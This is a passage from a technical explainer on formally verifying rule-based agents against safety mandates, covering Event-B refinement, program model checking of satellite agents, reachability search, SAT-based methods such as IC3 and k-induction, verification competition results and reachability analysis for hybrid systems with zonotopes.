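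They used UPPAAL to check whether one copy of the model could apply a rule that makes a proposition true while another copy applied a rule that makes it false. This was possible, so the two rules conflict. They also found that the model could never apply one of the rules, and concluded that the designer must remove it. That advice goes too far, because the rule is unreachable only under the assumed starting facts. The rule applies when a certain proposition is false, and nothing in the model makes it false. If a user of the real expert system could enter that fact, the rule would fire.

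Pira and colleagues report no run times, but they claim that their method avoids an explosion in the number of states. For m rules they count (3 + m)² states, which gives 64 in their example. This counts only the locations of the two copies. A state also includes the value of every proposition, and five propositions with three values each have 243 combinations. That number triples with each added proposition, so the total number of states can still grow exponentially.

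*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) studies a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot's rules derive a risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then determine whether the robot accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. Dyoub and Lisi turned the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions. The net has 12 places and 12 transitions, and its reachability graph showed no missing links, contradictions, loops or redundant rules.

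Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model that they had discussed with domain experts. The robot's rules had no variable for the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine, and they lacked the experts' rule that the robot should try again later if the immediate risk is low but those consequences are serious. The reachability graph couldn't reveal these omissions, because a model built only from the rules contains only what the rules mention. After Dyoub and Lisi added the missing parts, the new version still failed one of the two test cases in the reference model.

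An engineer who writes the model by hand may copy the rules wrongly, and the program that runs may differ from the rules. Automatic translation reduces the first risk. *Analysis and verification of ECA rules in intelligent environments* (2018) describes vIRONy, a tool that turns the rules of smart buildings into logical problems for existing solvers. Such tools are still needed. *Rule Conflict Detection and Resolution Technology in Smart Home IoT* (Xia, 2026) still starts from the problem that smart-home rules can send the same device conflicting instructions.

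### Refinement from an abstract model to code

Another approach starts from the mandate and works towards the program. In Event-B, a formal method for developing systems in stages, the engineer describes a system by its variables, its *invariants* and its *events*. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. An event has a guard, which determines when it can happen, and an action, which changes the variables. An if-then rule fits this form well, with its condition as the guard.

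Software then generates *proof obligations*, small logical statements that someone has to prove. For each event and each invariant, the obligation has this form:

invariant ∧ guard ∧ action ⇒ invariant after the action

If every obligation is true and the invariant holds at the start, the invariant is inductive, so it holds in every reachable state and there is no need to list the states. For the tank, the invariant "the level is at most 8" meets all three obligations. The rule that leaves the valve as it is applies at levels 4 to 6, and the level then rises by at most 2, so it ends at 8 or below. The opening rule applies at level 3 or less, so the level ends at 5 or below. The closing rule makes the water fall, so a level that was at most 8 stays at most 8.

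With the slow sensor, the obligation for leaving the valve unchanged fails because the guard now ensures only that the *previous* level was between 4 and 6. The current level could be 8, and a rise of 2 would take it to 10. This failure reflects a real fault, but an obligation can also fail for a safe system if the invariant is too weak to exclude unreachable states that would lead to a violation. The engineer then has to find a stronger invariant.

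The engineer develops the model by *refinement*, making a series of models that each add detail to the one before. The first could be a tank that has no valve, only a level that may change to any value from 0 to 8. The next model would add the valve and the rules, and the one after that the sensor. At each stage, further proof obligations require every step of the detailed model to be a step that the simpler model allows, so properties proved early carry over to later models. Pereverzeva calls this correct-by-construction development. At the end, the engineer writes a program from the most detailed model or has a tool generate it.

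Industry has used this style of proof on a large scale. According to Atelier B's *ATB proof system* (2023), the company's prover can handle the complete software of an automatic train protection system, averaging 10 seconds per obligation. Each component is limited to 3,000 obligations, which would take over eight hours at that rate. An obligation may come with hundreds or thousands of hypotheses, most of which don't help to prove it.

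Brezovan and Badica (2018), in *Using the Event-B Formal Method and the Rodin Framework*, model an expert system's knowledge base in Event-B to check that it is consistent. Their example is written in CLIPS, a language for expert systems. Brown, Martin and colleagues use Event-B to state safety constraints on AI that helps people manage diabetes. *Formal specification and verification of rule-based artificial intelligence systems using Event-B* is the broadest treatment, and models how an engine monitors conditions, activates rules and carries out actions. Its invariants and theorems cover safety, liveness, and freedom from conflicts, redundant rules and *livelocks*, in which rules keep triggering one another without achieving anything. In a case study of SmartAir, an AI-driven fan controller, the method detected conflicts between rules, eliminated redundant behaviour and prevented livelocks.

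The tools are still under development. Verdier, Voisin and Ait-Sadoune present version 3.10 of Rodin, the main platform for Event-B, in the *Rodin Workshop 2025 proceedings*. *An Event-B Sequent Prover in Prolog and ProB*, by Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, describes a second prover that can load Rodin's proof obligations and implements almost all of its proof rules, so engineers need not rely on a single program.

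Even after refinement, the code generator or the compiler can introduce a fault that the proofs don't cover, unless someone has verified both. The prover may also be unable to prove some requirements. Androutsopoulos (2004), in *Specification and Verification of Reactive Systems with RSDS*, generated code from specifications checked with an older relative of Event-B, and noted that that method's prover needed help from the user and couldn't prove temporal properties. If the rules existed before the Event-B model, as with a CLIPS knowledge base already in use, the engineer has copied them into the model by hand, and the proofs cover that copy rather than the original rules, which the engine still runs.

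### Checking the agent program itself

The third approach runs the real program inside the model checker instead of building a separate model of the agent. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes such a system, AJPF, for belief-desire-intention agents, whose rules are called *plans*.

Dennis and colleagues wrote interpreters for several agent languages in Java. The interpreters run on Java Pathfinder, a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. Java Pathfinder can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different continuation, so it can work through every possible execution. The interpreter signals to the checker whenever the agent has reached a new state. Whoever writes the interpreter chooses the points in the agent's cycle where this happens, and the checker would miss a violation that appears and disappears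 between two of these points.

The program still needs an environment, so the researchers look through the code for every perception that could reach the agent, such as "a thruster is broken", and write a small test environment that supplies these perceptions at random. The checker treats each random choice as a branch and follows every outcome. This covers any behaviour of the world that those perceptions can express, but each additional yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations to check.

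Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied AJPF to agents that control satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation. It has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has a spare fuel line in case the first breaks. The team had already tested the agents in simulation and on hardware in a laboratory. The checks ran on a dual-core laptop with an operating system from around 2012:

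| Agent and environment | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster can fail | if its plans work, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite, one thruster can fail | the same, if switching fuel lines always solves the problem | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Satellite, all three thrusters can fail | if planning works, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
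| Leader of four satellites, one formation | it never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader of four satellites, two formations | if all respond, a square formation is eventually followed by a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

In the longest of these checks, AJPF explored about 3.5 states per second. Mocha had covered far more in a similar time because it represents large sets of states together, whereas AJPF executes real code state by state. At that speed, the one-thruster property was too large to check in reasonable time with assumptions about all three fuel lines, so the result does not cover the other two thrusters.

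The checks nevertheless found faults that testing had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for some rapid changes, for example when it had already abandoned a manoeuvre and then received news of another broken thruster. The team added plans for these cases. *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, describes a similar discovery. If a satellite received an order to go elsewhere while recovering from a fuel leak, it could end up trying to move to two places at once. The researchers found this when they failed to verify that the satellite would always get back on its path.

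One of the formulas for the leader shows that the translation problem remains even when the program itself is the model. The sentence in the table forbids giving one satellite two positions. But the formula as printed requires only that a satellite with the left position not have both the middle and the right, so a leader that assigned it the left and the middle would satisfy the formula.

Program model checking removes the risk of miscopying the agent's rules, but it covers only the part of the system that runs inside the checker. For the satellites, this left out the flight controller and the software that turns sensor measurements into beliefs. The method also requires the deployed agent to run on an interpreter that behaves like the one used in the check. Dennis and colleagues worked on exporting the models to faster checkers. Dyoub and Lisi mention a later use of AJPF, from 2015, to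 check a robot component that simulates the outcomes of possible actions and picks the most ethical one.

### Beliefs and choices instead of outcomes

Most of the satellite properties deliberately concern what the agent believes. A conventional safety check is meant to establish □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment from now on". Fisher and colleagues instead check □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They also want an agent never to intend anything it believes will lead to something bad.

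One of their reasons is that nobody can model the real world exactly, and users of the result won't find the assumptions hidden in a detailed attempt. They also compare the agent to a human pilot. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. Engineers can examine an agent's choices, so they can prove that it will try to keep the aircraft safe instead of having to assume it, as they do with a pilot. The method also separates an agent that causes harm through a mistaken belief from one that knowingly chooses a dangerous action.

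The tank with the slow sensor shows the limitation of this approach. The agent meets the requirement that it never leaves the valve open when it believes the level is 7 or more. It does so on every run, including the one that ends at level 10, because at level 8 it believes the level is 6. An owner whose mandate is about the actual water level would also want to know whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. Fisher and colleagues accept this limitation and treat that as a separate question for other methods.

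Dennis and colleagues combine the two parts in a search-and-rescue example, where a robot looks for a person buried somewhere on a grid of nine squares. They used the checker to establish that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when they share a square, it always knows which square it is in, and the person stays still. With these, they used a theorem prover to derive that the robot really does find the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

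The unmanned-aircraft study used three of Britain's Rules of the Air. The agent must turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, must make any turns near an aerodrome to the left unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. Fisher and colleagues turned each rule into a formula about the agent's beliefs and verified it on an agent in a simulated environment. The first formula requires the agent to believe it is heading right whenever it believes something is approaching. The second requires it not to believe it is heading right if it is changing heading near an aerodrome without other instructions. An aircraft that met another head-on in those circumstances couldn't satisfy both. Fisher and colleagues note that verification can reveal such inconsistencies in the rules.

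Dennis and colleagues also checked a cruise-control agent. Other researchers had already proved that the car avoids collisions if it keeps a certain following distance. AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, even if the driver appears to be braking and accelerating at the same time. Together the two results support the claim that the car won't hit the one in front, as long as the agent never mistakes an unsafe distance for a safe one, which Dennis and colleagues assumed but did not check.

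## Computing the reachable states when there are finitely many

The checker computes the model's reachable set R and compares it with the unsafe region U. If the model has finitely many states, a simple search gives the exact answer. But even a modest set of rules can have more states than any computer can store, so researchers have mostly worked on ways to avoid listing them.

### Searching forward

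The checker keeps a set of the states it has found and a queue of those it still has to examine. At first, both contain just the starting states. The checker then repeats these steps:

1. If the queue is empty, pass the rules.
2. Take the oldest state from the queue. If it is in U, reject the rules.
3. Otherwise, work out every state one step away, and add any new ones to the set and the queue.

The search on the tank is shown below. In the table, 5c means level 5 with the valve closed and 5o means level 5 with the valve open.

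| Steps from the start | New states | States one step further on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5c | 4c |
| 1 | 4c | 3c |
| 2 | 3c | 4o, 5o |
| 3 | 4o, 5o | 5o, 6o, 7o |
| 4 | 6o, 7o | 7o, 8o, 6c |
| 5 | 8o, 6c | 7c, 5c |
| 6 | 7c | 6c |

The last row leads only to 6c, which the checker has already found, so the search ends. Ten of the 22 states are reachable, the highest level is 8, and the rules pass. The two tests described at the start, with the water always rising by 1 or always by 2, visited eight of these states and missed 8o and 7c.

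Now suppose the designer changes the rule so that the valve closes at level 8 instead of 7. At 7o the agent leaves the valve open, the water can rise by 2, and the search finds 9o after five steps. If the checker has recorded the state from which it first reached each new state, it can recover the whole run from the start: 5c, 4c, 3c, 5o, 7o, 9o. Because the checker examines older states first, it is guaranteed to give the designer a shortest run that breaks the mandate.

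### Why the search ends

The search can also take the form of an equation. Let R₀ be the set of starting states I, and let

Rᵢ₊₁ = I ∪ Post(Rᵢ)

Then Rᵢ contains every state that some run reaches in at most i steps. These sets can only grow, and a model with N states allows at most N − 1 additions, so two successive sets must be equal after at most N rounds. The tank example takes seven rounds. Once two successive sets are equal, the final set R satisfies R = I ∪ Post(R), so applying the operation again changes nothing. Such a set is called a *fixpoint*.

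R is also the smallest set that contains the starting states and that no step leaves. Any set Y with those two properties contains R₀. If Y contains Rᵢ, it also contains every state one step from Rᵢ, and therefore Rᵢ₊₁. So Y contains all of R.

Any set Y of this kind that has no state in U is therefore enough to prove that the rules pass. For the tank, the Event-B invariant "the level is at most 8" describes such a set. Eight of its 18 states are unreachable, but it is much easier to describe than the exact set of ten reachable states.

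The argument that the search must end relies on N being finite. If the water level can be any real number, or the program has unlimited memory, the search might keep finding new states forever.

### Searching backward

The checker can also search backward from U. Pre(X) is the set of states with at least one step into X. The checker adds Pre(U) to U, then adds the predecessors of those states, and so on until it finds no new states. The rules violate the mandate exactly when the resulting set contains a starting state.

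For the tank, searching backward is quicker than searching forward. No step takes the water from level 8 or below to a forbidden level. The only step into a forbidden state is the fall from level 10 to level 9, and level 10 is already forbidden, so the search ends after one round with the same four states it began with. The starting state isn't among them, so the rules pass.

Backward search takes less work than forward search when few states lead to U, as here, or when there are many starting states. It wastes work when many states lead to U but no run reaches them. U can also be very large, because a mandate usually restricts one or two variables and leaves the others free. Adding ten yes-no variables to the tank, for example, would turn its four forbidden states into 4,096. Checkers that search backward therefore usually work with formulas that describe whole sets of states.

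Backward searches also need a description of the steps that works in reverse, such as a formula relating each state to the next, which can be solved for either state. AJPF can't search backward this way because it runs the real agent program.

### How the number of states grows

A model with n yes-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states. Forty variables would be few for an expert system, but they give about 1.1 trillion states. At five bytes each, a list of them would take 5.5 terabytes.

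Independent components also multiply the number of reachable states, as in Rakib's artificial problem. If ten tanks run side by side and only one takes a step at a time, the combined system has 10 billion reachable states. This growth is called *state explosion*.

Listing states still works for some real agents, such as the satellites described above. For models with billions of states, checkers need to reason about many states at once.

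### Decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* describes a set of states using yes-no questions about the variables, always in the same order. The answers lead to "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges branches that would continue identically and leaves out any question whose answer makes no difference.

For example, four binary digits can represent the tank's level. To check whether the level is at most 8, the diagram first tests the digit worth 8. If that digit is 0, the level is at most 7 and the state is in the set. If it is 1, the state is in the set only if the other three digits are all 0. These four tests describe 18 states. With ten more yes-no variables in the model, the same four tests would describe 18,432 states.

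The checker also represents the allowed steps as a diagram, with one group of variables for the old state and another for the new one. It combines this diagram with the one for Rᵢ to compute all the successors in one operation instead of state by state. It can also easily detect when the search is over, because each set has exactly one fully merged diagram for a fixed order of questions. This is how Mocha handled the 128-fact version of Rakib's problem.

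The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. Take the set of states in which a 20-bit sensor reading equals a 20-bit level. If the questions cover the first digit of each, then the second digit of each, and so on, the diagram needs about 60 questions. If they cover the whole reading first, it needs more than a million, because every possible reading must be distinguished before the questions reach the level. For some sets, such as those that involve multiplying two large numbers, every order gives an enormous diagram.

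### Looking for violations with a SAT solver

*Bounded model checking* avoids computing R and asks whether there is a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. The checker writes I(s) for "s is a starting state", T(s, s′) for "a step leads from s to s′" and U(s) for "s is forbidden". It then builds a formula about a run of k steps:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (U(s₀) ∨ … ∨ U(sₖ))

It gives this formula to a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values of yes-no variables that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they describe a counterexample state by state. If it finds that there are none, no run breaks the mandate within k steps.

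When the tank's valve closes at level 8, the solver finds nothing for k = 4 but finds the run to level 9 for k = 5. The formula grows only in proportion to k, and good solvers can handle formulas with very many variables, so the method is well suited to finding faults.

Searching only the first k steps is less suited to proving that there are no errors. The original tank reaches all of its states within six steps, so finding no error with k = 6 rules errors out, but drawing that conclusion requires knowing that six steps are enough. In some models the number of steps needed is huge. A counter made of n yes-no variables that goes up by one at each step needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to reach its highest value, and a search with any smaller k would miss an error that occurs only there.

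### Proof by induction

Induction can prove that a condition P holds throughout runs of every length, using formulas about a single step. The proof has the same form as in Event-B, but a SAT solver can carry it out. The solver searches for a step from a state that satisfies P to one that doesn't. If there is no such step and P holds in every initial state, P is an inductive invariant.

The proof can fail even when P is true of every reachable state. Suppose the tank's owner adds the mandate "never level 8 with the valve closed". The forward search shows that the rules obey it, because 8c is not among the ten reachable states. The proof still fails, because the solver finds a step from 9c to 8c, in which the water falls by 1. No run reaches 9c, but the new condition doesn't exclude it, since its level isn't 8.

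The remedy is to strengthen P to "the level is at most 8, and it is never 8 with the valve closed". State 9c then no longer satisfies P. The water can get to 8c only by falling from level 9, so no state that satisfies the stronger condition leads to 8c. The Event-B proof showed that the first half is inductive by itself, so the whole condition is inductive. The difficult part is finding what to add. It takes only a moment's thought here, but a large rule base may need hundreds of such conditions.

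*k-induction* sometimes makes the addition unnecessary. The checker assumes that P has held in k states in a row, rather than in just one, and shows that it must hold in the next. It must also confirm, with a bounded check, that P holds in the first k states of every run.

The proof of the original condition, "never 8c", fails for k = 1 because of the step from 9c, and for k = 2 because of the path 10c, 9c, 8c. For k = 3 the solver would have to find a state that leads to level 10, and none exists, so the proof succeeds. The longer assumed history excludes the unreachable states, so nobody has to describe them.

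Loops among unreachable states can make k-induction fail. If the model also allowed the water to stay at level 9 for a step with the valve closed, a run could remain at 9c for any number of steps before going to 8c, and the proof would fail for every k. The usual solution is to consider only runs that never repeat a state. With that restriction, k-induction eventually proves or refutes the mandate for every finite model, although k may have to be impractically large.

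### Finding the stronger condition automatically

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, searches for the missing conditions automatically. It keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the starting states. Each later Fᵢ contains every state reachable in at most i steps, possibly along with others, and IC3 removes states from Fᵢ only where the proof requires it.

For "never 8c", F₁ starts as every state except 8c. The checker queries the solver for a state in F₁ that leads to 8c, and the solver returns 9c. The checker then tests whether any state in F₀ has a step to 9c. None does, because F₀ contains only 5c, whose only step is to 4c, so the checker can remove 9c from F₁.

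Removing states one at a time would be no better than listing them, so the checker looks for a larger group that it can remove for the same reason, such as all the states with a level of 9 or more. After that, nothing in F₁ leads to 8c. F₁ has no steps into the removed group either, so the checker can remove the same states from F₂. F₁ and F₂ are now equal, so no step leaves F₁, and the checker has found the condition that was missing above, that the level is at most 8.

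If the mandate can be broken, the checker finds a state that leads to U, then a state that leads to that one, and so on back to a starting state. This chain of states is the counterexample. Each solver query covers only one step, so the formulas stay short even when the run is long.

How well this works depends on which groups the checker removes. If the groups are too small, it may have to remove very many. Abstraction refinement also uses sets that are deliberately too large, but it starts from a simplified model and adds detail when it finds a spurious counterexample.

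### How hard the problem is

If all the states and steps are already listed, checking reachability takes time proportional to the length of the list. Rules and formulas describe a system much more compactly, but checking reachability from such a description is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

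A program can check reachability with little memory. To find out whether state t is reachable from state s within 2ⁿ steps, it can try every state m as a halfway point. For each m, it checks whether m is reachable from s within half the steps and then, reusing the same memory, whether t is reachable from m within the other half. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. This takes n levels of splitting with about n bits at each, so for 40 yes-no variables the program needs a few thousand bits instead of terabytes. However, it repeats so much work that it would never finish in practice.

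The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE because a computer with limited memory is a transition system. Its states are the possible contents of the memory, and U can be the states in which the computer has answered "yes". A fast method for checking every set of rules would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists expect no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Decision diagrams, k-induction and IC3 all work well on many practical models, but each takes exponential time on some others.

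Bounded model checking is easier in theory, because for a given bound k it is no harder than SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time. In October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. These results remove the support for lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, but they don't make checkers faster, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

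### What current checkers can solve

Competitions are the best evidence of how the methods perform, because the organizers run every tool on the same problems with the same limits. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results on circuits, with one hour and 120 gigabytes of memory for each problem. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) covers the software competition SV-COMP, which allows 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers a Petri net contest that allows 30 or 60 minutes and 16 gigabytes.

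| Competition | Problem | Questions | Answered by the winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 2025 | circuits described bit by bit | 330 | 274 (rIC3) | 83% |
| Hardware, 2025 | circuits with arrays of memory | 310 | 165 (Pono) | 53% |
| Software, 2026 | can a C program reach a forbidden point? | 14,375 | 8,053 (CPAchecker) | 56% |
| Software, 2026 | several properties of real software | 4,394 | 1,920 (Mopsa) | 44% |
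| Petri nets, 2026 | formulas about reachable states | 62,496 | 60,138 (Tapaal) | 96% |
| Petri nets, 2026 | figures for the whole state space | 7,812 | 5,490 (tedd) | 70% |

The shares of problems solved aren't comparable across competitions, because each competition chooses its problems differently. The hardware organizers started with about 20,500 problems, removed the more than 5,400 that all participants could solve within 10 seconds, and drew a sample from the rest. The 83 percent solved by rIC3, which is built around IC3, therefore understates how often it would succeed on ordinary circuits. It proved 175 of the circuits safe and found violations in 99. The organizers also ran the 2020 version of an earlier winner, which solved 255, only 19 fewer than rIC3.

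The two rows for Petri nets show the advantage of not computing R. A tool has to cover the whole state space to count the states, but when it checks one particular condition, it can ignore anything that doesn't affect that condition. Some of these nets are very large. A supply-chain model new for 2026 has up to 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions.

The overall share in the software competition doesn't show how much results vary between kinds of program. Almost half of the 14,375 reachability tasks come from a single category, called Hardness. In the results by category from SV-COMP (2026), CPAchecker scored 927 of 929 possible points on software product lines, where one code base produces many variants of a program. On hardware designs rewritten as C programs, every tool scored less than a quarter of the possible points.

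The category closest to rule-based agents has 1,263 event-condition-action programs, which repeatedly read an input and apply whichever rule fits. CPAchecker got 59 percent of the points there. VeriAbsL, whose developers no longer take part, got the highest score, 67 percent. Generic checkers thus handle many rule-based programs automatically, but an engineer can't count on getting an answer.

If a tool runs out of time or memory before it finds a violation, it hasn't shown whether the rules obey the safety mandate. The engineer has to treat the rules as not having passed, then simplify the model, try another method or give the checker a stronger condition.

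Wrong answers are much rarer than missing ones. On the reachability tasks, CPAchecker raised two false alarms and passed no faulty programs. The scoring encourages this caution, since a correct proof earns 2 points, while a false alarm loses 16 and passing a faulty program loses 32.

An engineer can also verify a pass independently. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2024) explain that the hardware competition requires tools to supply a certificate with an inductive property, which a separate program verifies with SAT solvers. For the tank, the certificate could be "the level is at most 8". Someone can confirm that this condition is inductive and excludes every forbidden state without knowing how the checker found it.

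In the bit-level tracks of the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, nine of the 992 certificates that tools produced for passed checks were incorrect. An incorrect certificate doesn't prove that the circuit is unsafe, but the organizers no longer count the answer. Solving the problems took 900 hours, and verifying the certificates and example runs took 33 hours. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) also found that checking certificates takes only a fraction of the total time.

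Such evidence is harder for software tools to produce. ESBMC-kind, which uses k-induction, answered 9,729 of the reachability tasks correctly and none incorrectly, while CPAchecker answered 8,418 correctly. But no independent tool could confirm the evidence for 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's answers, so the competition organizers didn't count them and CPAchecker won.

Independent checks are likely to matter more as developers use AI to write the checkers. Kordon and colleagues mention that the developers of one new tool, TY, used generative AI. The organizers judged TY's reliability on 45,041 of its answers and found 147 wrong, while three established tools made no mistakes.

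## Computing reachable states for continuous quantities and time

The tank's rules passed their check in a model where the water level is always a whole number. In a continuous model, the level can be any real number. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 units of water per second, a closed valve lets the level fall by 1 unit per second, and the agent reads the level and applies its rules once a second. The same three rules then permit the readings 5, 4, 3, 4.9, 6.9, 8.9. At 6.9 the water is just below the closing threshold of 7, so the agent leaves the valve open for another second and the level rises to 8.9, above the limit of 8.

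This run can't occur when levels are whole numbers, because the highest level below 7 is then 6, and a rise of 2 from there ends exactly at the limit of 8. With real numbers, the agent can leave the valve open at any level below 7, so the water can rise to almost 9. Closing the valve at 6 restores compliance because the level then stays below 8.

An engineer could still use the finite search by having each whole number represent a range and forbidding every range that contains a forbidden level. That check would have rejected the original rules. But ten quantities with 100 ranges each give 10²⁰ combinations, so tools for continuous systems mostly compute with sets of real-valued states.

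### Hybrid automata

A *hybrid automaton* is a transition system for something that changes smoothly most of the time and abruptly now and then. Its state consists of a *mode* and the values of some continuous variables. The tank has two modes, valve open and valve closed, and two continuous variables, the level x and the time τ since the agent's last reading. The rest of the automaton describes how the state changes:

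- *Flows* give the rate of change of each variable in each mode. With the valve open, x rises at any rate from 1 to 2. With it closed, x falls at a rate of 1. In both modes τ rises at a rate of 1, like a clock.
- *Guards* are the conditions under which the mode may change. The guard for closing the valve is τ = 1 and x ≥ 7.
- *Jumps* are the abrupt changes themselves. Every jump of the tank sets τ back to 0 and leaves x as it was. If the agent takes a reading and leaves the valve alone, the automaton jumps back into the same mode.

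A guard only permits a jump. To force one, the engineer adds a condition for staying in the mode, here τ ≤ 1. Without it, the agent could put off its next reading forever. Forgetting such a condition can change the checker's verdict. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of cars changing lanes that lacked such a condition. The model therefore allowed a car to stay in its lane behind a slower one, and the checker correctly reported a collision.

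The tool Verse builds the automaton from rules written in ordinary Python. In one example, a cruising car moves to the left lane if the map has one and another car is 6 to 8 metres ahead in the same lane. The engineer writes the map and the sensors separately from the rules. A sensor can return a range of readings, in which case Verse treats a rule as applicable if any reading in the range satisfies its condition. Li and colleagues proved that the runs of the original scenario and those of the automaton correspond exactly, so nobody has to copy the rules into a modelling language by hand.

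### Why exact answers are rare

A search through finitely many states always ends, but a search through the states of a hybrid automaton may not. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger and colleagues identified much of the boundary between the kinds of hybrid automaton for which some program can always decide reachability and the kinds for which none can. Reachability is decidable when every rate lies in a fixed range, guards compare single variables with constants, and any jump that changes a variable's range of rates also gives that variable a new value from a fixed range. Automata whose only continuous variables are clocks, the kind that the model checker UPPAAL works with, meet these conditions.

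The tank falls outside this class because the level keeps its value when the valve closes, even though its rate changes from between 1 and 2 to −1. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem becomes undecidable even if only one variable breaks the last requirement and all the others are clocks. No program can therefore give the right answer for every automaton of the tank's kind, although this particular tank is easy to analyse by hand.

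Reachable states are harder to compute when quantities follow differential equations, because the rates then depend on the state. Even for linear systems, where each rate is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs, one can compute the exact reachable set only in rare special cases (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation.

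### Advancing a whole set at a time

Most tools start with the set of possible starting states and repeat four steps:

1. Advance the set by a short time step.
2. Enlarge it to cover the states passed through during the step and the error of the calculation.
3. Test whether it overlaps the unsafe region.
4. Cut it at the guards. The part that satisfies a guard jumps and carries on in the new mode, and the part that can stay carries on in the old one.

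One-second steps are enough for the tank because the level moves in one direction between readings. Once the agent has opened the valve at level 3, the level is somewhere in [4, 5] after one second and in [5, 7] after two, so a few additions cover infinitely many runs. If the closing threshold is 7, every level below 7 keeps rising for another second and the set becomes [6, 9), which overlaps the unsafe region. If the threshold is 6, only levels below 6 keep rising, and they end in [6, 8).

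For a linear system, step 2 takes more work. Wetzlinger and colleagues describe the usual calculation, which multiplies the set by a matrix to find where its states will be at the end of the time step. The tool then covers all the straight lines between the old set and the new one, and enlarges the result because real paths curve. It also adds a set to account for uncertain inputs, such as the tank's varying inflow. For nonlinear equations, many tools use simpler equations that approximate them near the current set, and add a bound on the difference.

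The tool computes reachable states up to a chosen time, the *horizon*, and a passing result covers only that period. If every newly computed set eventually lies inside sets the tool has already explored, the search has reached a fixpoint and the result holds for all time. Many published checks stop at a horizon of a few seconds.

### Zonotopes and the test for overlap

The tool needs a way to store its sets that makes these steps cheap. A popular choice is the *zonotope*, which has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ called generators:

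Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ : every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }

In two dimensions, two generators give a parallelogram and three usually give a hexagon. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators, and both operations are exact.

Testing for overlap is just as easy if the unsafe region is a half-space, the set of points x with a·x ≥ b for some vector a and number b. The largest value of a·x in the zonotope comes from choosing each αᵢ as 1 or −1, whichever makes its term positive. The zonotope and the half-space are therefore disjoint exactly when

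a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₘ| < b

Suppose the tank's inflow is constant but unknown, and the tool tracks it together with the level. The current set has centre (6.5, 1.5) and generators (0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), where the first number in each pair is for the level and the second is for the inflow. The second generator represents the fact that a higher inflow goes with a higher level. For the limit on the level, a = (1, 0) and b = 8. The left side is 6.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 7.4, which is less than 8, so the set does not intersect the unsafe region.

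If the valve stays open for another half second, each level rises by half the inflow. The centre moves to (7.25, 1.5), the first generator stays the same, and the second becomes (0.75, 0.5). The sum is now 8.4, and the set overlaps the half-space.

A mandate that limits several quantities forbids several half-spaces, and the tool tests each one. An obstacle is harder to check because it is the intersection of several half-spaces. A zonotope that misses at least one of these half-spaces also misses the obstacle. But a zonotope can overlap all of them and still miss the obstacle, so the tool then needs a test that takes more computation.

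### How errors build up

The sets a tool computes tend to become looser as the analysis goes on. This happens, for example, when the tool uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the state circles around a point, turning by 45 degrees at each step. A square of starting states turns without changing size, but the smallest such box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide. If the tool replaces the set with such a box at every step, then after one full turn the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it started. Specialists call this growth the *wrapping effect*.

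Zonotopes can rotate, so they avoid this loss. But their lists of generators grow with every addition, so tools merge some generators into a box to keep the lists manageable, which brings back part of the error. According to Wetzlinger and colleagues, computing each set directly from the starting set avoids the wrapping effect but takes more computation.

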